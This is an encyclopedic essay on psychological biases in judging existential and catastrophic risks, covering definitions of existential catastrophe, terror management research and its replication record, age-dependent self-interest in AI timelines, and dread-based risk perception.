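# Psychological bias in judging catastrophic and existential risks

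## What counts as an existential risk, and what counts as a bias

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what its future could have been worth. Researchers most often discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so estimating how likely one is, or deciding how much effort the risk deserves, depends on judgement. Psychologists have known for decades that people misjudge danger in systematic ways. Fear of death might make a disaster seem closer than it is, while never having seen one might make it seem further off. Research on psychological bias in this field tries to find out which of these errors people make, how large they are and in which direction they skew judgement. This research needs philosophy as much as psychology, because calling a judgement biased requires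 some idea of what an unbiased one would be.

The field has a fairly clear starting point in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, which applied findings from the heuristics-and-biases programme in cognitive psychology to planet-scale disasters. Researchers in that programme study the mental shortcuts (heuristics) that give people quick and mostly serviceable answers, and the systematic errors (biases) that come with them. Yudkowsky's list includes judging how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind, hindsight bias, overconfidence, looking only for confirming evidence, and the bystander effect, in which people in a group are slower to act in an emergency than people on their own.

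Most of the errors Yudkowsky chose would lead people to neglect extinction. Residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, and he reasoned that people may likewise underrate a disaster that nobody remembers. But he did not think all the errors ran in that direction. Adding details to a story can make it feel more probable even though they make it less probable. He used his own forecast as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter he thought the statement was gibberish.

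The chapter's weak point is that its evidence came from studies of other topics, such as undergraduates forecasting when they would finish a thesis and engineers predicting when an embankment would fail. Yudkowsky admitted that there were not yet any experiments specifically on existential risk. He had noticed that people who would take great offence at a proposal to destroy Paris will discuss the end of humanity calmly, but he offered this only as an anecdote. Psychologists have since begun to run the experiments he asked for.

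### Global catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

"Global catastrophic risk" is the loosest of the terms in use. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković apply it to anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", as quoted in a guide to the definitions by the research group Convergence Analysis. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, says the term has no single precise definition. Two disasters from which humanity recovered give an idea of the lower end: the influenza of 1918, which killed 25 to 50 million people, and the Second World War, which killed about 60 million.

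Human extinction, the end of the species, is easier to grasp than existential catastrophe. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper for a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later specified that the extinction had to be premature and that the potential had to be for *desirable* development. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He did not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or whatever might descend from us, according to his own explanation, cited in *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

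Not everyone adopted Bostrom's definition. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* quotes the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which described an existential risk as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Extinction is easier to verify than the loss of a desirable future, because people will disagree about which futures are desirable.

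An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster. Ord gives the example of a civilisation that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. Nobody dies, and life goes on at its present level, but if the future could have been far better, most of its potential value is lost. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which harms the child without causing immediate suffering.

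Writers also confuse the risk with the event. Convergence Analysis cites a model of laboratory pandemics in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie give each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of extinction. They presumably meant a one in ten thousand chance of causing extinction.

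### Looking for a definition that works

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, went through the possible definitions one at a time, looking for cases that each gets wrong.

Greaves amends her starting definition, the extinction of the human species, to the *premature* extinction of *Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life*. She adds "premature" because humanity will die out eventually even if it lasts as long as physics allows, and nobody making decisions today should treat that distant end as a catastrophe. She drops "human species" because nothing would be lost if our descendants merely evolved into what biologists would call a new species. Replacement by artificial minds is a harder case of the same kind. She specifies "Earth-originating" because a flourishing alien civilisation in another galaxy would not make up for our disappearance, while humans who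 had moved to other planets would still count as survivors.

The amended definition is still too narrow. Suppose a nuclear war leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. Intelligent life survives, but nearly everything people hoped for from the future is lost. A definition that excludes such outcomes misses much of what worries people who study the subject.

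Greaves therefore turns to a definition based on value. An existential catastrophe might be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct right now. But small acts can have enormous, unforeseeable consequences. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly alter who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of the people who would not otherwise have existed might found a permanent world dictatorship. On this definition, helping the stranger would then have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not fatal to the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and *not* helping might just as easily have led to one. Still, the natural fix is to count only losses that the evidence would lead one to expect.

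That brings in expected value, the average value of all the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, had already proposed a definition along these lines. In Greaves's more careful version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is value, and p represents the probabilities that the evidence supports before the event. Similarly, p_C is p adjusted on the supposition that C happens, and p_X is p adjusted on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The "large fraction" is α. Greaves suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

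Suppose immediate extinction scores 0 and the future as we now expect it scores 100. A war that leaves an expected score of 5 loses 95% of that value, which exceeds the 90% threshold. A pandemic that kills a billion people, but after which civilisation recovers enough to leave an expected score of 97, loses only 3%. It would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, but far from an existential one. A future of suffering on an astronomical scale, which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* calls a suffering catastrophe, could score below 0 and so be worse than extinction.

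Greaves uses an example to show why it matters how we interpret "on the supposition that C happens". A dictatorship takes over the world, and people are miserable but expect to overthrow it. However, the regime controls an AI technology that makes it permanent, and one day the public finds out. If we simply update our probabilities on the news, expected value collapses, so the discovery counts as the existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the news only revealed damage that the takeover had already done. Greaves's solution is counterfactual imaging, in which we consider what the world would be like if the discovery occurred, while holding fixed everything the discovery could not have caused. Learning about the regime's technology does not create it, so the takeover, not the discovery, counts as the catastrophe.

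Bostrom and Ord prefer the word "potential", which could mean the best future that remains possible. Greaves challenges this reading with another example of a dictatorship, this one with a 1% chance that people will one day overthrow it. If a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 2, the best possible future is still worth 100, so humanity's potential has not shrunk on this reading. But expected value has fallen to about 3 (1% of 100 plus 99% of 2). Potential could instead mean what humanity would achieve if it behaved as well as it could, but that leaves out the scenarios in which we expect it to behave badly, such as permanent tyranny. Greaves concludes that the only good reading of "potential" makes it the same as expected value.

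Her preferred definition is the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She includes permanence to exclude an admittedly unrealistic case in which a sadist creates a vast number of tortured people this century, after which everything returns to normal. For most purposes, an existential catastrophe can be defined more simply as an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, through extinction or another permanent loss. An existential risk is a risk of such an event.

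All of this measures other outcomes against extinction, which only works if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity and acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. Some give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without us. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the related complaint that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk using utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist values that most people do not hold. (Transhumanists want technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits, and longtermists think shaping the far future is among the most important things we can do.) The complaint seems fair to me when someone defines "desirable development" only as space settlement.

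This objection is weaker against Greaves's formula, in which V can stand for whatever a person thinks valuable. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, makes nearly the opposite objection, that the standard vocabulary encourages people to use rules of thumb when they should work out expected value.

### How people use the term

Outside philosophy, people use "existential risk" and related terms loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples from the debate about AI, including an article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in which "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" seem to mean the same thing. The paper proposes using "existential risk" to mean primarily the risk of human extinction. That would end much of the confusion, but it would leave permanent tyranny without a name.

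In *The ordinary meaning of existential risk* (2022), Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked how people ordinarily understand the term and how that understanding might inform lawmakers. The Legal Priorities Project, the legal research group where both worked, listed the paper as under review in its report for that year. If one survey respondent takes "existential" to mean extinction and another includes permanent dictatorship, they are answering different questions, and a pollster could easily mistake the gap between their answers for a difference in how worried they are.

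### Classification, probability and priority

Someone who claims that engineered pandemics are an existential risk and that governments should do more about them is making three judgments: that such a pandemic could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects (classification), that one is likely enough to matter (probability), and that the risk deserves more effort than it gets (priority).

A bias can distort one of these judgements without affecting the others. Someone who has just watched a film about a plague may think a plague more likely without changing her view of what it would do to civilisation. Someone numb to large numbers may classify a risk correctly and get its probability right, but give it no more thought than a regional flood.

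Survey respondents can rate a risk as unlikely but severe, and can raise their estimate of its probability without much change in the priority they give it. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US voters and AI experts both rated existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, as much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much greater in impact. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, while agreement that the problem should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. The difference is weaker evidence than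 it looks because agreement had almost no room to rise. The audience had also chosen to attend, and Soares is one of the book's authors.

A problem can also deserve priority without counting as an existential risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, without any appeal to longtermism. If they are right, pandemic prevention could deserve far more money than it gets, whether or not a pandemic would be existential. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reject Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus for anyone who wants to improve the long-term future, because it treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. On their view, which values and institutions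 become locked in could matter a great deal even where there is no threat of existential catastrophe.

The question of what counts as an existential risk is not fully separate from the question of bias. On an expected-value definition, whether a nuclear war counts as existential depends on how likely civilisation is to recover from it. A person who underestimates human resilience will therefore class too many disasters as existential, even if she estimates the chance of war correctly.

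### Bias and disagreement about values

A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, as distinct from random error. If a thousand people guess the yearly deaths from stomach cancer and their guesses scatter evenly around the true figure, the guesses contain many errors but no bias.

A judgment can count as biased because it conflicts with a known fact. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people judged that accidents kill as many as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. Judgments can also count as biased because they are inconsistent with each other, which can be seen without knowing the real risk. Yudkowsky describes business students, due to fly to Bangkok, who said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 for cover on the flight home, while another offered $7.44 for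 cover on the entire trip, including that flight.

Researchers can't compare guesses about human extinction with a track record, so they have to identify bias largely by checking whether people's judgments are consistent. They may also use a moral standard, for instance that value should count the same whoever enjoys it. They then need to argue for that standard, because a person who departs from it may reject it rather than be biased.

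Suppose humanity ends because births stop. Nobody alive minds, and the last people die comfortably in old age. Ruth and Tom agree about when this would happen, how likely it is and how many people would otherwise have lived. Ruth thinks it would be terrible, because she counts the welfare of everyone who ever lives and billions of good lives would be missing from the total. Tom holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The missing people never exist, so he thinks it would not be bad for anyone.

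More data would not change either of their minds. One of them may well be mistaken, but the mistake would be ethical, and an experiment that traced Tom's calm or Ruth's horror to a quirk of psychology would not by itself show who was wrong. A better definition would not settle the disagreement either, as Greaves notes of such disputes in general. If "existential catastrophe" just means premature extinction, Ruth and Tom agree that this event qualifies but disagree about how bad it is. If it means an enormous loss of value, they agree that any such catastrophe is dreadful but disagree about whether this event is one.

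Suppose Ruth calls a future mild on Monday, when it is described as a peaceful end, and terrible on Friday, when the same future is described as ten trillion people who never get to live. By her own standard, at least one of those answers is wrong, and if most people who share her principles shift in the same direction, that is a bias. But few people have a finished moral theory, and someone whose answer changes may have noticed a consideration she had overlooked.

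Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning that every uncomfortable true idea will resemble at least one psychological error, so a critic who suspects bias should begin by finding the factual mistakes. In the 2024 survey of voters and experts, for example, the voters thought existential risks from AI were more likely than the experts did. This could reflect public alarm or complacency among people who know the technology well, and we cannot tell which from the gap alone.

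## Fear of one's own death

An event that killed everyone would also kill you. The wish to stay alive is among the strongest human motives, so it is an obvious possible reason why people misjudge the risk of human extinction.

Suppose Maria judges disasters only by how likely they are to kill her. A pandemic that kills half of humanity at random gives her a 50% chance of dying. One that kills everyone gives her a 100% chance, so she rates it as twice as bad, even though only the second pandemic would end humanity's future. Neither an asteroid due in two hundred years nor a permanent dictatorship that would leave her alive and fairly comfortable troubles her.

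Maria is making no mistake if she cares only about her own survival. But most people who argue about existential risk say they care about what humanity would lose. If they rank disasters as Maria does, they are biased by their own standard, because they overrate deadly threats that are close and overlook catastrophes that are distant or kill no one.

The effect of fear of death on estimates of probability is harder to predict. A frightened person might see danger everywhere or refuse to think about it. Social psychologists have a well-developed theory of how people cope with knowing they will die, and it has been used to support both predictions.

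### Terror management theory

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986, building on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They observed that humans, like other animals, strive to stay alive, but unlike other animals know that they will die, which could paralyse them with terror. According to the theory, people manage this terror through a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs about what life means and how a good person behaves.

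A worldview protects people from the fear of death by offering a kind of immortality to those who live up to it. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* distinguishes literal immortality, such as heaven or reincarnation, from symbolic immortality, which people gain by contributing to something that will outlast them, such as a family or a nation. Self-esteem is the feeling that one is meeting the worldview's standards. Scott's (2019) master's thesis on the theory, *Awareness and Athanasia*, compares self-esteem to arcade credits, which people try to collect to earn a "continue".

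If worldviews protect people from the fear of death, reminding people of death should make them cling to their worldviews more tightly. This is the mortality-salience hypothesis. In a typical experiment, some participants write about what will happen to them as they die, while others write about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. After a few minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the researchers measure "worldview defence", for example how strongly Americans prefer an essayist who praises the United States to one who criticises it. Scott reports that in an early study, from 1989, judges who had just thought about their own deaths set an average penalty for a prostitute more than nine times as high as other judges did.

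*The influence of mortality reminders*, a study of how safe people thought takeaway food was during the pandemic, explains that theorists distinguish two kinds of defence against the thought of death. People who are consciously thinking about death use "proximal" defences. They try to get rid of the thought by suppressing it, denying or playing down the danger, or doing something to make themselves safer. Worldview defence is a "distal" defence, which is supposed to begin once the thought has left awareness but is still active.

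### Why extinction is an odd case

A soldier may take comfort in the thought that his country will survive him, and a novelist may hope to have readers in a hundred years. Extinction would leave no country and no readers. It therefore threatens these buffers against the fear of death as well as the person, so patriotism should be much less comforting when nobody will survive.

Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025), in *Apocalypse Now*, tested this idea at the University of Bern. Participants watched a video that was apocalyptic, destructive but not apocalyptic, or neutral, and some in each group were also reminded of death (a mortality salience manipulation). The researchers then measured worldview defence and how readily thoughts of death came to mind. These thoughts came most readily to people who had both watched the apocalyptic video and been reminded of death, but worldview defence in that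 group fell, whereas the theory would ordinarily predict a rise.

The destructive video is the most useful part of the design because, without it, a drop in worldview defence might just reflect the shock of watching destruction. Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2024) reported in a conference poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense*, that the split between death thoughts and worldview defence did not appear when they paired the destructive video with the death reminder. They concluded that the split was specific to extinction.

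That fits the theory well, but other explanations are possible. A film about the end of the world might also lower worldview defence by making national quarrels look petty, without any failed search for immortality. Neither measure shows whether the viewers came to think extinction more likely or wanted more done to prevent it.

Scott's thesis comes closer to measuring a judgement of probability. He reasoned that if people hope to live on through their nation, a reminder of death should make them believe the nation will last longer. If the same applied to humanity as a whole, people would underestimate the risk of extinction because they need something to outlive them. He had 102 Canadian students write about either death or dental pain and then mark, on a line from 0 to 10,000 years, how long Canada would last. Among students who identified strongly with Canada, the death reminder raised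 the estimates. But across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor its interaction with national identification had a statistically significant effect, and Scott recruited fewer students than he had planned.

In a second study, the effect appeared among Americans who identified strongly with their country, but only if they had little belief in an afterlife. Scott had a theoretical reason for focusing on this group, since people who expect to go to heaven have less need of a lasting nation. Still, the more narrowly a researcher has to define a group to find an effect, the more easily chance could have produced it.

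### How the main effect has fared

Until about ten years ago, the mortality-salience hypothesis looked very well supported. A meta-analysis of 164 studies, cited in *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and outcomes such as worldview defence, which is large for social psychology. However, many of the studies were very small, and journals tend to publish positive results.

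Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to reproduce a classic 1994 experiment on how reminders of death affect preferences for pro-American and anti-American essayists. Twenty-one American laboratories collected data from more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, while the rest followed a protocol written with the original researchers' advice. The project was meant to find out whether expert advice helps a replication succeed, but it couldn't because the effect appeared in neither group. The overall difference between people reminded of death and the control group was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

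Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, argued that the replicators had departed from their own plan, which, as the three read it, required at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, so the choice of rules probably doesn't explain the failure. The timing might explain it, because the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, and Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in a blog post on *Many Labs 4*, acknowledged that one of the original authors would not have run the study around Donald Trump's election. But *Mortality salience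 effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two further failures, one with 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory.

An earlier step in the proposed causal chain has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death makes death-related thoughts more accessible in 3,447 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. In one test, participants completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced on average only 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six.

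Thoughts of death were also strongest immediately after the writing task and weaker after a delay. This contradicts the belief of many terror management researchers, who build a delay into their experiments because they think people first suppress thoughts of death and that the thoughts return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the replication, treats the contradiction as a serious problem for the theory. Rife and colleagues suggest it may be possible to prime thoughts of death without making people defend their worldviews.

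Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed the whole literature of more than 800 studies. They used several methods to correct for unpublished failures, which gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most studies were too small and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier estimate.

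Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post using the same data, is much harsher. It estimates that only 11% of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, would have produced a significant result. The margin of error extends down to 5%, the rate expected by chance if death reminders had no effect. On this reading, at most 15 studies offer credible evidence for the hypothesis, because their results are too strong to attribute to chance, and even those might reflect errors or fraud.

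The blog post shows that the published record can't rule out an effect of zero, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. The difference hardly matters for judgements about existential risk, because an effect this hard to find in the laboratory is a poor explanation for why millions of people do or don't worry about AI. The Bern experiment has the same weakness. Its finding about death thoughts is consistent with the 22-laboratory replication, but its more interesting finding concerns worldview defence, an effect that the large replications have failed to reproduce.

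### Alarm or avoidance

Fear of dying could affect how people think about extinction even if terror management theory is wrong. Someone who hears that a technology might kill her may become alarmed, see it as more dangerous than the evidence warrants, and demand that governments stop it. She may instead avoid the fear by changing the subject, deciding that the experts are exaggerating, or agreeing that the danger is real and then never thinking about it again.

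Terror management theorists can explain both reducing a danger and denying it, since they count both as conscious defences. This makes the theory hard to refute here, because either response will seem to confirm it unless a researcher specifies in advance who will respond in which way.

Research on climate change provides some evidence of avoidance. *The Existential Threat of Climate Change* (King and Williamson, 2024) found that reminders of death and reminders of climate change both lowered pro-environmental attitudes among 273 college-age participants. If the same happened with AI, warnings about extinction would make people less willing to act against the risk.

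Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this is roughly what has happened. They write for people who want the public to demand regulation of AI, and they think slogans such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" set off defences against thoughts of death. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would be better at moving people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

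Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

This result is useful for planning campaigns, but it is weak evidence that people avoid the subject because they fear death. The researchers did not measure thoughts of death or vary how strongly the messages evoked them. If people recoil from messages about dying, those about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they did better than those about inequality and mental health. The children's theme doesn't fit this explanation either. It was among the most persuasive, even though focus group participants kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots.

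The paper offers two other explanations. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress may seem unrealistic to them. They also engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives, and most people have lost a job or know someone who has, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The same point may explain why the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war, shifted public opinion, a result that is awkward for the avoidance theory. Trippenbach and colleagues think the film worked because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that frightening people with mass death can mobilise them.

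Respondents may simply have found the extinction messages hard to believe, or doubted that a petition would help. Wording also matters a good deal when each theme has only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. This kind of survey also only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place might still persuade plenty of people who saw it on its own.

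Other surveys show little sign of avoidance. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies in the United States and China, participants called preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. The psychologist Matthew Billet, quoted in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, describes belief in the end of the world as "surprisingly common across America". People might still avoid the subject in daily life, but they can evidently face it when asked.

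### When self-preservation favours haste

Both predictions assume that a person who wants to live and thinks clearly would be cautious about AI. That isn't always true, because AI might prevent the death she would otherwise face.

Suppose that if developers build advanced AI today, there is a 10% chance that it kills you and a 90% chance that it ends ageing. If they wait ten years, they can reduce the risk that it kills you to some lower figure, r. But in each of those years, you have some chance, m, of dying of something else.

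If they go ahead now, your chance of reaching the world without ageing is 90%. If they wait, you have to survive the ten years and then survive the AI, so your chance is (1 − m)^10 × (1 − r). Waiting is better for you only if

r < 1 − 0.9 / (1 − m)^10

For someone with a yearly mortality of 1%, roughly that of an American in their early sixties, the chance of surviving the ten years is about 90.4%. That is barely above the 90% chance of survival without waiting, so waiting improves their odds only if it cuts the risk from AI to below about 0.5%. Someone in their twenties might have a yearly mortality of 0.1% and a 99% chance of surviving the decade. Waiting improves their odds if the risk falls below about 9%, a modest reduction. For anyone with a yearly mortality above about 1.05%, waiting lowers the chance of survival even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

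The figures depend on the strong assumptions that you care only about your own chance of reaching a life without ageing, and that such a life is worth the same whether it starts now or in ten years. Another assumption is that your yearly mortality stays constant. In reality it rises with age, which makes waiting worse than the figures suggest. The last two assumptions are that AI ends ageing immediately if it doesn't kill you, and that nothing else will end it during the wait.

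The calculation also gives no value to the ten years you spend waiting, an omission that matters more when AI would add fewer years to your life. If a successful AI would give you an average of 1,000 more years, counting the years of waiting at full value raises the older person's threshold from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If it would give you only 100, waiting is better even if the risk stays at 10%, because you get most of a decade of life before taking the gamble. The argument for haste is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to extend their lives enormously.

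Economists have reached similar conclusions with more elaborate models. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers when society should continue with AI if it could bring much faster economic growth but might also cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With the logarithmic utility function that economists often use, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 10% yearly growth. If that value falls faster than the logarithmic function assumes, the acceptable risk drops to a few percent, because people who already live well gain little from consuming more and have a lot to lose by dying.

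If AI also cut mortality in half, the acceptable risk of extinction would rise from 4% to 25% or more, Jones says in SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. Even people who care little about getting richer can value extra years of life as much as the years they stand to lose. However, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model and finds, with corrected code, that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

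A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want different things, without either being biased. The older person would be biased if her hope for a cure led her to underestimate the danger. There is a hint of something like this in a 2018 experiment that Scott describes, in which reminders of death made people without a strong belief in an afterlife more favourable to technologies for extending life indefinitely. Given how other mortality-salience findings have fared, the result needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

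This arithmetic gives the same answer whether AI has a 10% chance of killing only you or a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the second seems worse to you, the reason must be something other than self-preservation, such as dread of losing everyone you know, attachment to the human species, or concern for the people who would have lived later.

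## Dread and the risks that feel catastrophic

Many people are more afraid of plane crashes than of heart disease, although heart disease kills far more people. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* attributes this to how the deaths happen. A crash kills many people suddenly, violently and in one place, while heart disease kills them one at a time. The wish to stay alive can't explain the difference, because someone who cared only about surviving would worry more about heart disease.

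Dread is psychologists' term for the feeling that a risk is uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic. If people use dread to decide which disasters are existential, they will tend to pick out sudden, horrible ones and overlook slow, undramatic ones.

### How psychologists measure dread

The usual method for studying how people perceive risk is the psychometric paradigm, which researchers developed in the 1970s. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the best-known account of it. Researchers give people a list of hazards, such as nuclear power and commercial aviation, and ask them to rate each one on several scales, such as "controllable" to "uncontrollable" or "not fatal" to "fatal".

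Many of these scales overlap, since people tend to rate the same hazards as both fatal and catastrophic. Researchers therefore use factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying factor. A scale that correlates strongly with a factor is said to "load" on it.

In Slovic's work, two factors captured most of the pattern in how people rated hazards. The dread factor combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, feelings of dread and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. In an early survey of 30 hazards, nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Respondents dreaded X-rays, which also involve radiation, much less.

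More recent studies have found a messier structure. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), published in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analysed how Americans saw the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the dread response loaded on the dread factor in all four cases, but in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. People can evidently feel powerless about something without thinking it deadly. This matters for judging existential risks because some existential catastrophes would leave people alive but without control.

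Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on nine scales, the largest set so far. A single dread-like component explained far more of the variation in the ratings than any other, and correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought each item was. The second component explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and unfamiliarity, which should belong to a separate "unknown" factor, were at least as closely related to the dread-like one.

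How dreadful a hazard seems to people predicts fairly well how risky they will say it is, but that doesn't show that the dread comes first. People might dread a hazard because they already believe, perhaps correctly, that it is dangerous.

### From feeling to judgement

Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, distinguish "risk as feelings", our fast and instinctive reactions to danger, from "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence. People who use the "affect heuristic" judge a risk by their feelings instead of analysing it. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define affect as the goodness or badness that a thing has for someone, whether or not that person is conscious of feeling it. Consulting that impression is much quicker than weighing the pros and cons of something like pesticides.

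The main evidence that people judge risk by feeling is that they usually see riskier technologies as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit probably go together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. People would link high risk with low benefit if they derived both judgements from one overall feeling about a technology. But they could also produce this pattern without relying on feeling, by working out the technology's net benefit and reporting it on both scales.

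Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate the two explanations by rushing people. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so it should strengthen the link if feelings are responsible for it. The link was stronger in the hurried group, where the average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37, compared with −0.12 in the other group. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

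The result is less decisive for correlations within each student's own ratings across the items, which averaged −0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without. That difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The unhurried students didn't deliberate for long either, taking about 127 seconds over their risk ratings, compared with 101 seconds in the hurried group.

In a second experiment, people received information designed to make a technology such as nuclear power look better or worse overall, and their judgements of its risks and benefits shifted accordingly. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits across three technologies. The exception was that people told that a technology had few benefits did not rate it as riskier. Still, this finding has replicated much better than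 the effect of death reminders on worldview defence.

The affect heuristic can distort judgements of catastrophe in either direction. People who find a technology frightening tend to overrate its dangers and may also dismiss its potential benefits, while people who enjoy using it tend to underrate its dangers. Someone who likes her AI assistant might conclude that advanced AI is safe, although the assistant's charm is very weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

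People also tend to focus on a frightening outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "probability neglect". A parent who pictures a kidnapping may be just as frightened when the chance is one in a million as when it is one in ten thousand, though the second chance is a hundred times greater. Yudkowsky's business students, who offered more to insure one flight than the whole trip, may also have neglected probability.

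Probability neglect would make people overrate a vivid catastrophe with a negligible chance of happening. It could also make them overlook a danger that arouses no feeling, since they may not react much when its probability rises from 1% to 10%.

### A hundred deaths or a thousand

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) argue in *The Risks We Dread* that dread stops growing with the size of a disaster at around 100 to 150 people. This is roughly the size of a typical social circle, meaning the family, friends, colleagues and others with whom a person is in regular contact. If they are right, dread is not useful for ranking disasters larger than that.

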